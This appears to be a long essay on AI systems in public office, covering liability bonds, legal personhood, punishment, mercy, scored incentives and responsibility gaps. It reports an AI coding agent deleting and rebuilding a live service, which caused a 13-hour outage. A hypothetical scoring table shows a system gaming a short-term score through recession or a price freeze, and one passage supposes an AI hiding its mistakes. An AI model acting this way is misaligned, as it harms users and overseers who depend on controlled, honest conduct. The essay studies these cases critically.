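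None of this would work for interest rates. If a mistaken half-point rise cut a national income of 3 trillion by 1%, it would cost 30 billion, more than almost any supplier could set aside, and nobody could say which bankruptcies it had caused. Countries use unemployment benefits to help people hurt by a recession, without asking who was at fault. They could still do so if a machine set the rate.

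### Making the AI itself pay

An account in the AI system's own name would go further than an ordinary bond, because the system would have to be a legal person, able to own property, owe debts and appear in court. That status doesn't require a mind, since companies have it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 Parliament declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

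Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, revive the idea in a more flexible form. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up, so an AI system could be sued without having the right to vote. Their main precedent is the law of the sea. A ship can do great damage while foreign companies make its owner hard to reach, so courts let claimants sue the ship itself, and can seize and sell it to pay them. They also draw on ancient Rome, where an owner could give a slave a fund, called a peculium, to trade with, and was liable only up to its value. They suggest a "digital peculium", capital or insurance that an AI system would have to hold against the harm it might do.

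Their strongest case is an AI system with no owner, such as one that still earns enough to pay for its own servers years after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there may be nobody else to sue. But an AI system with public power always has a state behind it, which chose to use it and can pay. The comparison with ships also fits such a system poorly. Seizing a ship hurts the owner, who wants it back and can't simply copy it. A court that seized a copy of a model would have nothing worth selling, and the ministry could start another copy. Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that a system under sanctions could clone itself and obtain new credentials unless the law made identities hard to change.

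Critics of the European proposal argued that electronic persons would mainly protect the people behind them. One of their examples was the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Because the council was a legal person, the House of Lords held that creditors could not recover its debts from those governments. A government could, intentionally or not, shield itself in the same way by making an AI officeholder a legal person. If parliament gave the system 5 million and sole responsibility for its decisions, victims with losses of 10 million would recover only half, whereas today they could at least try to sue the state.

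Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay for the harm it does, but they rarely do, and an independent AI system might have nobody giving it orders. Once an electronic person's account is empty, a claimant has nothing left to pursue, whereas a human who runs out of money can still apologise or go to prison.

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the largest American companies are registered, is considering something close to an electronic person for business. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the case for it. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading work on the plan. An AI agent would manage the new kind of company, which could own property and defend lawsuits in its own name, so victims would have a specific company to claim against. A single owner would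 have to keep it adequately funded. The owner would not be liable for the company's debts, except for failing to fund it, committing fraud through it or wilfully breaking the law. Officials could suspend any of these companies, and the trial would end after 30 months.

The plan's value to victims depends heavily on how much money the company must hold. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), leaves the secretary of state to set the minimum. Quinn (2026) notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the bill would also exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law, and that nobody had introduced it by 19 November. Jenkins (2026), who writes about corporate law, asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of such a company from liability.

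Other states have instead banned legal personhood for AI. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the first bans were in Idaho, which also excluded animals and "environmental elements" in 2022, and Utah, which followed in 2024. Tennessee excluded AI from its definition of a person in April 2026, according to Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation. Liebman shows that North Dakota, which is often listed among these states, removed the ban from its bill before passing it and left only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a ban that does not appear to have become law. Its sponsor told Kiowa County Press, in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, that it would stop companies shifting responsibility for accidents "onto the AI".

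A ban on legal personhood for AI need not hurt victims of a public AI system, because a bond can compensate them without the system owning anything. A bank can hold the money, and a tribunal can order the bank to release it. Legal personhood therefore seems to add almost nothing to compensation for public decisions, and it could reduce compensation if it let the state avoid liability.

### Whether anything could punish an AI

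Money from a bond compensates a victim whether or not anybody did wrong, so paying it is not a punishment. Under a standard definition that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in 1959, punishment must involve pain or something else people normally consider unpleasant, must be for breaking a rule, and must fall on the person who broke it or supposedly did. Someone other than the offender must impose it deliberately and with legal authority.

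A court could easily meet the requirement of authority by ordering an agency to fine a model, delete it or retrain it. Finding a penalty that would be unpleasant for the model is harder. A fine takes money that the model has no use for, unless its developer built it to want money. Deletion may not matter to a model that places no value on continuing to exist. Retraining changes how a model behaves, but like repairing a lift, it is not necessarily a punishment.

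Leibo and colleagues write that sanctions can, among other things, remove a faulty agent from operation and correct its behaviour. These effects don't require anything unpleasant for an AI system, so they are useful but are not punishment. Leibo and colleagues also mention a proposal to let AI systems own property so that they would have something to lose. That might deter a system, but it would also give the system a reason to hide its mistakes, as caring about keeping its post would.

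Some future AI system might be able to suffer. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But the ability to suffer would not be enough to make punishment fair. An agency may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copy that refused a claim may have stopped running seconds later. Punishing the remaining copies would be like punishing a caseworker's identical twins for the caseworker's decision. It would also be strange to build a machine that can suffer just so that a court can punish it. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) instead recommends designing AI systems with as little capacity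 for consciousness as possible.

Punishing a company is a crude way of punishing the people in charge of it. When a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, thousands of employees lost their jobs, though most of them had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when the firm had almost disappeared. Defenders of punishing AI can point out that courts convict and fine companies even though companies can't feel pain, but a company contains people who can, whereas a fine on an AI officeholder that owned its own account might not affect anyone.

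Punishment usually requires a guilty mind as well, and the law can presume one. Delaware's draft bill presumes that an AI agent intended everything it did and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. A similar presumption could help victims of an AI officeholder win a claim for misfeasance, which otherwise depends on what the official knew. This would be a good way to settle who gets compensated, but it wouldn't make the system deserve punishment.

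Since human officials are not punished for honest mistakes either, this matters mainly in cases of corruption. In Pennsylvania, Judge Mark Ciavarella sent children to private detention centres while he and a fellow judge took $2.8 million from the builder and co-owner of the centres. He got 28 years in prison in 2011. In 2022 a federal court ordered the two judges to pay their victims more than $200 million, which the victims will probably never see. A bond would have compensated those children much better, but many would surely still have wanted him in prison.

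If somebody bribed an engineer to make a sentencing model fill the same detention centres, a court could imprison both of them. But a model might also learn to send too many children there because of a training flaw that nobody intended or could have noticed. The state could then compensate every child and retrain the model, but it would have nobody to imprison.

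## Asking whether the decision-maker lives with the consequences

Judge Ciavarella went to prison under the same criminal law he had applied to children. Honest officials are also affected by their own decisions. A central bank governor who lets inflation rise sees their own savings lose value, and a judge who upholds a tax has to pay it. An AI system has no savings and pays no tax, so its decisions don't affect it in these ways.

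The idea that rulers should live under their own rules is old. In 1788 James Madison, in *The Federalist 57*, defended the planned US House of Representatives against the charge that it would sacrifice the many to the few. He relied mainly on frequent elections, but added that members could "make no law which will not have its full operation on themselves". He thought this gave rulers and the people common interests, without which governments degenerate into tyranny.

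Madison was writing about elected legislators, and he trusted a vigilant public to stop them from exempting themselves from the laws they passed. But even an elected Congress left itself out of many workplace laws for decades, and ended most of those exemptions only in 1995.

### Whether a judge must be someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, turned a related idea into an argument against AI judges. They wanted an argument that would still work once machines made fewer mistakes than people. It runs roughly as follows:

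1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so anyone who judges others must also be someone whom others could judge. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this role-reversibility.
2. Judgment on these terms is a form of self-rule. The judge and the defendant can both say that the public has imposed these limits on itself, and that either of them could have been in the other's place.
3. Nobody can put an AI judge on trial or in prison, however accurate it is, so its judgments are not self-rule.

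Their main example is the jury, whose members come from the same public as the defendant. They suggest, with some humour, that a legal system will be ready for robo-judges when it has robo-defendants.

Equality can't require that a judge might end up in exactly the defendant's position. An immigration judge who is a citizen need not fear deportation, and no adult judge will be a defendant in a juvenile court. For most of Jamaica's history since independence, its final court of appeal has been the Privy Council in London, where mostly British judges apply Jamaican law. In 1993 those judges stopped Jamaica from hanging two men who had spent about 14 years on death row. Britain had abolished hanging for murder long before, so the judges took seriously a punishment they had no risk of suffering. Barbados, though, stopped sending its appeals to London in 2005, and supporters of such moves often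 argue that a self-governing country should have its own judges.

It is easier to defend the weaker requirement that judges live under the same general law as the people they judge, even if they will probably never break it. Human officials mostly meet that requirement, but an AI system doesn't.

The argument about self-rule is strongest for juries, since any citizen might serve on one, while hardly anyone could become a central bank governor. People can also rule themselves through a machine. Drivers who vote for speed cameras are still governing themselves when a camera catches them, because the camera only applies a limit that they chose. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can make people freer and more equal, because fewer people then have power over others and a claimant no longer needs a caseworker's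 goodwill. Their argument is convincing for a speed camera but much less so for a model that has to decide what "reasonably" means, since whoever trained the model has an influence over claimants that claimants don't have in return.

### Whether mercy needs a human judge

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that a democracy with human judges needs role-reversibility, but sees it as a means to other ends, which AI judges might serve differently. One such end, according to Frank Pasquale's Jotwell review of the 2019 article, is to make decision-makers take the process seriously. A human judge with nothing to fear from the law might grow careless about other people's freedom. A model doesn't get bored, so it may not need the same remedy.

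This reply doesn't work if role-reversibility is valuable in itself, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson said. But it puts the burden on them to explain what would be missing if an AI judge served all the other ends. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) makes a separate argument against AI judges.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that mercy would be missing if AI made the decisions. They hold that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it, even in principle.

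Mercy here means treating people better than they deserve. Suppose the rules call for a young man to serve two years in prison for theft and give no grounds for leniency, but the judge remembers being young and stupid and gives him probation. If a programmer wrote a rule that gave probation to everyone like him, the young man would be entitled to it, so it would no longer be mercy. If a program gave out probation at random, that would be a lottery, not mercy.

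The dilemma is serious for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model could read the file and choose leniency even though no rule required it. Whether this would be mercy depends on whether mercy requires feeling that one could have been the defendant. If it does, a machine that can never be a defendant can't be merciful, almost by definition, but the young man would go home either way. Brennan-Marquez has since put the point more cautiously. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a February lecture on the view that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, rather than impossible to automate.

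Scholars also disagree about whether criminal courts should show mercy at all. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the Texas Law Review, lists Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff among its defenders. Jeffrie Murphy calls it a vice that comes from dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel thinks it is unfair to both victims and offenders. Judges may also find it easier to be merciful to people who resemble them. In many countries, a president or monarch can already show mercy by pardoning people. A country with AI sentencing could leave that power with a person, though pardons usually reach far fewer people than lenient judges do. The question hardly comes up at a central bank, which sets one interest rate for everybody and can't spare a particular borrower.

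### How exposed human officials are

Most officials are unlikely to suffer much from their own decisions. Glynn and Sen, in *Identifying Judicial Empathy* (2014), collected details of 224 American appeals judges who decided cases about women's rights between 1996 and 2002. About 83% were men, and their average year of birth was 1932. Some of these cases concerned whether employers had discriminated against pregnant women. Given their sex, age and life tenure, hardly any of the judges could have faced such discrimination themselves.

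Rate-setters are not much more exposed to the consequences of their decisions. In November 2022 Adrian Orr, then governor of New Zealand's Reserve Bank, agreed before a parliamentary committee that the bank was deliberately causing a recession to bring down inflation. Over the next two years unemployment rose from a little over 3% to about 5%. Orr kept his post until he resigned in 2025 in a dispute over the bank's funding. According to RNZ's *Adrian Orr's $410,000 payout was in his contract, Nicola Willis says* (2025), the bank paid him NZ$1,182,300 in total that year, including a restraint-of-trade payment of NZ$416,120.

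Even so, what officials go through at home can change how they decide. Glynn and Sen compared judges who had the same number of children, which is similar to an experiment because parents don't choose a child's sex. Across 990 cases, mostly about discrimination at work, judges with at least one daughter voted at least partly for the woman's side about 7 percentage points more often than judges with only sons. Democratic appointees did so roughly 15 points more often than Republican appointees, so having a daughter made nearly half as much difference as the appointing president's party. Among the 21 judges with one child, having a daughter made a difference of 16 points.

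Having more daughters had no clear additional effect. Daughters also did not affect votes in a sample of about 3,000 cases on all subjects. Glynn and Sen think the most likely explanation is that judges learned from their daughters about problems the judges had never faced themselves. This would explain why the effect appeared mainly among men, though the data included too few women to be sure. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 16-point result comes from so few judges. *Family Ties* examines a similar effect in Congress and emphasises its limits.

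Some people would call this effect a fault. Weinberg and Nielsen's *Examining Empathy* recounts that Senator Jeff Sessions said of empathy at Sonia Sotomayor's 2009 confirmation hearing that "whatever it is, it is not law". His objection seems too harsh if the judges were learning facts that the older men among them had missed. It is much stronger against officials who are protecting their own families.

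McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin in the Game*, studied votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974. Legislators with a son of draft age were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with a daughter of the same age. On average, they were 12.7 points more likely to vote for it a year after the son passed the age limit than a year before. Legislators who had opposed conscription because of something they learned about war would still have known it afterwards, so McGuirk and colleagues conclude that self-interest explains the votes.

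An AI system could probably get the understanding of discrimination that the judges got from their daughters. A language model's training data contains more accounts of discrimination at work than any judge has heard, and an agency can check whether those accounts affect the model's decisions by changing the facts of a case and running it again. Unlike the legislators, the model can't have a family member at risk from its decisions. That may not matter much, because a legislator who opposes the draft only until his son is too old for it is protecting his own family while being willing to send other people's children.

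### When officials must have no stake

Madison, who later praised shared burdens, wrote in the tenth of the *Federalist Papers* that nobody may be a judge in their own cause, because their interest would bias them. Courts apply this strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside rulings that Lord Cottenham, a Lord Chancellor, had made in favor of a canal company because he had owned shares in it, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. An American federal judge who knowingly owns even one share in a company that is a party to a case must withdraw from it.

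Judges are not allowed to earn more for one verdict than for another. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction for possessing alcohol during Prohibition because the village mayor who tried the case got $12 for convicting and would have got nothing for acquitting.

These rules don't contradict the principle that rulers should live under their own laws. People want officials to have the same stake in a rule as everyone else, without a special stake in who wins under it. American conflict-of-interest law makes roughly this distinction. It can be a crime for an official to work on a particular matter in which they have a financial interest, but broad policies that affect a large and diverse group don't count as particular matters. A Federal Reserve governor with a mortgage can therefore vote on interest rates. Trading in shares is more dangerous, because officials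 have information that other investors don't. In 2021 the heads of the Boston and Dallas Federal Reserve banks stepped down after disclosures about their trading the year before, and the Federal Reserve then barred senior officials from buying individual shares.

A ban on special stakes also shrinks the pool of candidates. Don Brash, who had run the Reserve Bank, warned in *Labour's proposals for the Reserve Bank* that a country as small as New Zealand would struggle to find outsiders who were qualified to help set interest rates and had no conflicts. A couple of the bank's board members later gave up positions at institutions closely linked to those the bank regulates, after the NZ Herald drew attention to perceived conflicts.

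Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* includes disinterestedness among the qualities people want in a judge, who should not own shares in a defendant or be related to a party. An AI system looks ideal by this standard. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has recommended his AI minister partly because it has no relatives to favour.

The developer does have interests, though. A company that has borrowed billions to build data centres gains when interest rates fall. If someone sued that company and the court used its model to decide the case, the company would in effect be a judge in its own cause. As with the Lord Chancellor's canal shares, a sensible rule would be for the court to use a person or another developer's model, without anyone having to prove that the original model was biased.

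### Having other people live with the decisions

If an AI system can't live with the consequences of its decisions, the people who build and run it could. A parliament could require those people's tax returns and benefit claims to go through the system without exception. Congress did something similar in 2010, when it required its members to get their health insurance through the marketplaces its health reform was creating. The government later let members keep their employer's contribution to the premiums, which people who bought individual policies there generally didn't have.

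Making designers and managers subject to their own system would give them only a weak incentive to prevent mistakes. If 200 of them file tax returns through a system that gets 0.5% of returns wrong, about one person a year will suffer a mistake. Most of them will also have steady salaries, whereas Robodebt's mistakes fell on people with irregular work. An engineer who lives abroad wouldn't file a return. Like judges under the criminal law, the designers would be formally subject to the system but rarely affected by it.

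A panel of people affected by the system would know more about its mistakes than people it doesn't affect. A benefits agency could choose 12 claimants by lot, show them a sample of decisions every month, and let them suspend a practice, such as counting childcare against claimants, until the minister ruled on it. No member would review their own claim. The Federal Reserve's regional banks have a version of this, since their boards include both bankers and people who represent the wider public. In 2010 Congress stopped the directors who represent the banks from voting on who runs the regional bank, which helps supervise those banks.

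The panel would work best if Glynn and Sen are right that judges learned from their daughters, because claimants could teach a minister or a developer in much the same way. It wouldn't fully satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, since a machine would still decide each case. Pasquale also warns against reducing people to functionaries who gather data for more authoritative machines. Panel members with the power to stop the system would be more than functionaries, but only if the agency had enough caseworkers to manage without the system.

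### Tying rewards to results

Economists have suggested a more direct way to give central bankers a stake, which is to pay them according to inflation. The problem they wanted to solve is that a little unexpected inflation can create jobs for a while, which tempts the bank to allow it. Suppose the bank values that boost at b for each extra point of inflation, and that inflation of π points above the target does harm of ½π². Another point then adds harm of about π, so the bank lets inflation rise until π equals b. If b is 3, inflation ends up 3 points too high. The public comes to expect this, and the extra jobs never appear. If the bank has to pay a penalty of t for each point, it stops where:

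π + t = b

A penalty of 3 therefore brings inflation back to the target.

*Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, a 1995 chapter, discusses contracts that base a central bank's rewards solely on inflation. It adds that such a simple contract is no longer the best one if the bank doesn't share society's preferences. This is a serious limitation if the contract is applied to an AI system, whose training may have given it a slightly wrong goal.

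New Zealand came closest to such a contract. Walsh's *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (1995) interprets the law as a rule for dismissing the governor when inflation goes too high. Walsh worried that the government could renegotiate the target. In 1996 inflation rose above the agreed range of 0 to 2%, but the governor, Brash, kept the job, and that December a new agreement widened the range to 0 to 3%. A bank economist has since proposed changing the target to 2.5%, closer to what the Reserve Bank had actually achieved (RNZ, *Major bank calls for increase to inflation target*, 2025).

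An AI system would get a score in training instead of pay. Real interest rate decisions are too few, and take too long to work, to teach it much, so its developer would probably train it in a simulated economy. Suppose inflation there starts at 4%, the target is 2%, and the system scores 100 points a year minus 100 for each percentage point by which inflation misses the target. It could recommend any of three policies:

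| Policy | Inflation in years 1, 2 and 3 | Unemployment in years 1, 2 and 3 | Score for year 1 | Score for all three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rate rises | 2.8%, 2.2%, 2.0% | 5%, 5%, 5% | 20 | 200 |
| Very steep rate rises | 2.0%, 1.9%, 2.0% | 9%, 8%, 7% | 100 | 290 |
| Freezing prices and wages by law | 2.0%, 2.0%, 6.0% | 5%, 5%, 5% | 100 | −100 |

If the developer scores only the first year, the system gets full marks for causing a recession or talking ministers into a price freeze, but 20 for the policy most people would probably prefer. Such a freeze has a precedent. Conversable Economist's *New Zealand the Birthplace of Inflation Targeting* (2025) recounts that inflation there began to fall in 1982 only after the prime minister, Robert Muldoon, froze all prices and wages. By 1985, after the freeze had ended, inflation was back in double figures.

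Scoring all three years makes the freeze a bad choice, but the steep rises now score highest. Parliament could have the developer subtract points for unemployment above 5%. The steep rises add 4, 3 and 2 percentage points of unemployment, or 9 in total, and score 90 points more than the gradual policy. The system would therefore choose the gradual policy only if the deduction were more than 10 points for each percentage point of unemployment. Whoever sets the deduction is deciding how many jobs the country should give up for lower inflation. A parliament could at least debate and publish that number, which is more than most legislatures do when they write a central bank's mandate.

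The score would still leave out anything nobody had thought of, such as bankruptcies or inflation in the fourth year. Other targets have side effects too. In *Inflation Forecast Contracts*, Gersbach and Hahn (2012) modelled a contract that pays central bankers for accurate inflation forecasts. In the model, forecasts improved and economic output suffered, but the overall effect was beneficial. A sentencing system scored on low reoffending could do much worse, because it could get a nearly perfect score by keeping everybody in prison.

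A well-designed score may get an AI system to aim at roughly the right thing, but the system still doesn't live in the economy. If a central bank governor's brother loses his business in a recession, the governor may hear from him about damage that no target measures. A system that has learned only to maximise its score has no reason to look for that damage.

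## Working out who takes the blame

People who lose a business in a recession usually want somebody to be angry with. In the early 1980s, when the US Federal Reserve was fighting inflation with very high interest rates, farmers blockaded its headquarters with tractors. Builders posted lengths of timber to its chairman, Paul Volcker, because hardly anyone could afford to build a house. The farmers and builders knew who had raised the rates and could tell him what he had done to them. Politicians could also deflect blame by agreeing that rates were terribly high and pointing out that the Federal Reserve had set them.

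Blame therefore gives people who have been harmed somebody to hold responsible, and it also protects elected leaders. An AI decision-maker could protect leaders well while leaving the people it harms with nobody to hold responsible.

### Why politicians like to delegate

In *Legislative choice of regulatory forms* (1982), the political scientist Morris Fiorina asked why the US Congress sometimes sets up a regulatory agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. He found several possible answers, most of them compatible. One is that the agency takes some of the blame. Suppose a strict pollution law would earn a legislator 60 units of credit from people who want clean air and 100 units of blame from factory workers, a net loss of 40. If the legislator leaves the details to an agency, and so keeps half of the credit but only a quarter of the blame, the result is a net gain of 5.

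The economist Edward Kane applied similar reasoning to the Federal Reserve around 1980. He argued that politicians left it formally independent partly because it made a good scapegoat. They could press it for low rates in private and denounce it in public when its policy hurt people. The Fed tolerated this because it kept its powers and comfortable budget.

A political scientist's account of the Federal Reserve for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2016) supports part of Kane's argument. It describes how the Fed relies on politicians' support, particularly after crises, when lawmakers blame it for the state of the economy. But politicians don't always use a scapegoat when they have one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has discussed why the Biden White House didn't blame the Fed for the inflation that followed the pandemic, although many economists would have agreed.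 One likely reason is that Biden had chosen to keep the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, so some of the blame would have fallen on Biden.

Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials can try to talk their way out of trouble, put somebody else in charge, or choose procedures that leave little room for anyone's judgment, such as a fixed formula. An AI system lets a minister combine the last two, by saying that the system decided and that it applies the same method to everybody.

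### Whether protecting politicians is a merit

Some worthwhile decisions hurt a few people immediately and help everybody else later, so a politician who has to take the blame may never make them. For about a decade before 1988, Congress blocked nearly every closure of a major American military base, because each base had local members to defend it. Congress then let an independent commission draw up a list of closures, which would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. The first list closed 86 bases. Members could complain loudly about the closure in their own district while letting it happen.

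But voters can punish only the people they know to be responsible. If legislators keep the credit and an agency takes the blame, voters are angry with officials they can't vote out, and they re-elect the people who could have changed the policy. Legislators gain more from this arrangement when voters don't understand who decided what, so they have a reason to keep it confusing.

The base-closure commission would have worked even if every voter had understood it. Congress openly debated the commission, gave it criteria and kept the power to reject its list. The benefit came from a public promise not to interfere, and a parliament could make the same kind of promise about an AI system that sets interest rates. If an arrangement works only while voters misunderstand who is in control, it protects politicians at the voters' expense, which is not a good reason to delegate to either an official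 or an AI system.

An AI system is also easier to blame unfairly. When a finance minister blames a central bank governor for inflation, the governor can tell a parliamentary committee that government spending caused it, or resign and publish their own account. Ministers know this, so they are fairly careful about what they say. An AI system might answer the committee just as frankly, but only if the committee can question it without the minister's permission.

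### The responsibility gap

When a machine harms people, there may be nobody they can fairly blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. A manufacturer or operator is normally held responsible for what a machine does because they could have predicted and controlled it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

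Bharosa and van den Hoven make a similar point about governments. They list moral agency, freedom, control and knowledge as conditions for holding a person responsible, and argue that automated decision-making can undermine them. At a benefits agency, the caseworker who signs a model's refusal of a claim may not know how the model reached it. The head of the agency may know more about the model but have no control over that claim.

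In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, used autonomous weapons to make a stronger argument. He imagined an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He then considered who might be responsible:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The more autonomous it is, the less they control its choices.
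- The commander sent the aircraft into battle but didn't choose the target, and couldn't have predicted the choice.
- The aircraft did choose the target, but nobody can punish it, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow believes that an army can fight justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Someone who thinks public power can be used justly only if somebody is responsible for its effects could make the same argument against an AI officeholder, even one that made fewer mistakes than people do.

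In 2016 Danaher described a "retribution gap". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) explains his view that people have an innate desire to find and punish a culprit whenever they see harm. If a machine did the harm, there may be no suitable culprit, but people will still want to punish somebody. They may then pick a scapegoat or lose respect for the law. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Some Arizonans later attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld replies that a desire to punish doesn't justify punishing anyone, so people should learn to control it.

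### Philosophers who doubt the gap

Johannes Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's claim that the commander has no control. A commander who can decide whether to send the weapon has some control over whether it does harm, even without choosing the target. The same is true of a minister who could have kept human caseworkers but chose to install a model.

Daniel Tigard argues that holding people responsible involves several practices, including asking for their reasons, judging their character and imposing sanctions. An engineer may owe the victims an explanation without deserving a penalty. Peter Königs thinks believers in the gap have not made clear when it occurs or why it would be so bad. If a machine does less harm than the people it replaces, it seems odd to reject it because nobody is to blame for the harm that remains. Other philosophers think there may instead be too many candidates for blame,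 which Maximilian Kiener calls "responsibility abundance".

The sceptics have a good answer for most mistakes that a public AI system would make. If a system gets 5,000 decisions a year wrong, as in the bond example, the minister can't predict which people it will harm, but can learn from tests roughly how many. Claimants can reasonably ask the minister to defend that number. The minister can plead ignorance only about harms that careful testing would not have revealed.

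Even so, some of those 5,000 people would previously have had an official to blame and now may not. A caseworker who refuses a claim because she didn't bother to read the file has wronged the claimant and can apologise to him. But if a minister replaces the caseworkers with a model that makes half as many mistakes, the minister may have done nothing wrong. A claimant whose case the model gets wrong has a real grievance, but nobody was careless with his file. Human officials make honest mistakes too, so the lack of anyone to blame is new only in cases where a human would have been lazy, cruel or corrupt.

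An institution can also make somebody answer for harm that was not their fault. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes everyday moral praise and blame from accountability frameworks, in which an organisation uses rules to reward or penalise certain behaviour. It argues that these frameworks can bring moral benefits that everyday praise and blame can't. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned in 1982, three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. An official inquiry later decided that it would not be justified in blaming the government for the invasion, but his resignation had given an angry public somebody who answered for it.

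A country could make its welfare minister answer for a model's errors in the same way, whether or not the minister could have prevented them. That would not satisfy everyone who wants a guilty person to suffer, but it would give them somebody to question. The rule would work only if people blamed the minister, and they often blame somebody else.

### When the nearest employee takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

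Herzberg's death is a good example. The car's software repeatedly failed to identify her or predict her path, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she deserved some blame. But Uber had given her a job in which she seldom had to intervene, and people are bad at paying attention for hours when nothing happens.

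*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a more recent case at Amazon. In December 2025, an engineer was using Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to fix a fault in a service that shows customers their spending. The agent decided to delete the whole live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because the engineer's access permissions were too broad. Amazon normally required two people to approve such a change, but had not extended that rule to the agent.

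Medsker and Virmani warn that a compulsory human check can give an organisation both a legal defence and somebody to blame. Suppose a benefits agency has each caseworker approve 200 of a model's recommendations in an eight-hour day. That leaves less than two and a half minutes per claim, too little to read a medical report. If a claimant loses their home after a wrongful refusal, the file will contain the caseworker's signature but not the name of the person who set the target.

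The public may encourage this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked people in China who could legitimately give an account of a welfare decision that involved AI. The choices were the system, its developers and the bureaucrats who operated it. Participants preferred humans to the system, especially the bureaucrats. People seem to want an answer from whoever is closest to the decision, and that person may have the least power to change the system.

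### When leaders hide behind the system

Blame can also disappear when somebody senior hides behind a machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal money into the income of an honest business. In their example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject and could do so directly, but fears a row. The chair instead appoints a committee of people who already want to abolish it and, when colleagues complain, says that the committee decided.

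Their definition has five conditions. Applied to a minister who installs an AI system, they are:

1. The minister is morally responsible for some area, such as disability benefits.
2. The minister makes sure that the system plays a part in causing what happens there.
3. The minister suggests that the system has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how far the minister caused the results.
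5. As a result, the minister fails to account properly for them.

The fifth condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine another chair, who also expects a committee to abolish the subject but appoints it because of a sincere belief that the department should decide together. That chair has to explain only why they appointed the committee. The first chair also owes colleagues an explanation for abolishing the subject, and has used the committee to avoid giving one.

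The same condition can help us judge Fiorina's legislators. A legislator who sets up an agency because its experts know more about pollution can defend that choice openly. But one who knows exactly which rule the agency will write, wants that rule and then denounces it to voters is using the agency to avoid blame for their own decision.

The school district in Houston, Texas, used software called EVAAS to score teachers by their pupils' progress in tests, and used the scores to decide whom to dismiss as ineffective. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, since most studies find that teachers have only a small effect on test scores. Nobody could check a single score without recalculating all of them. The district therefore gave dismissed teachers a reason that was probably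 false and that they couldn't challenge. After a federal judge allowed some of the teachers' claims to go to trial in 2017, the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

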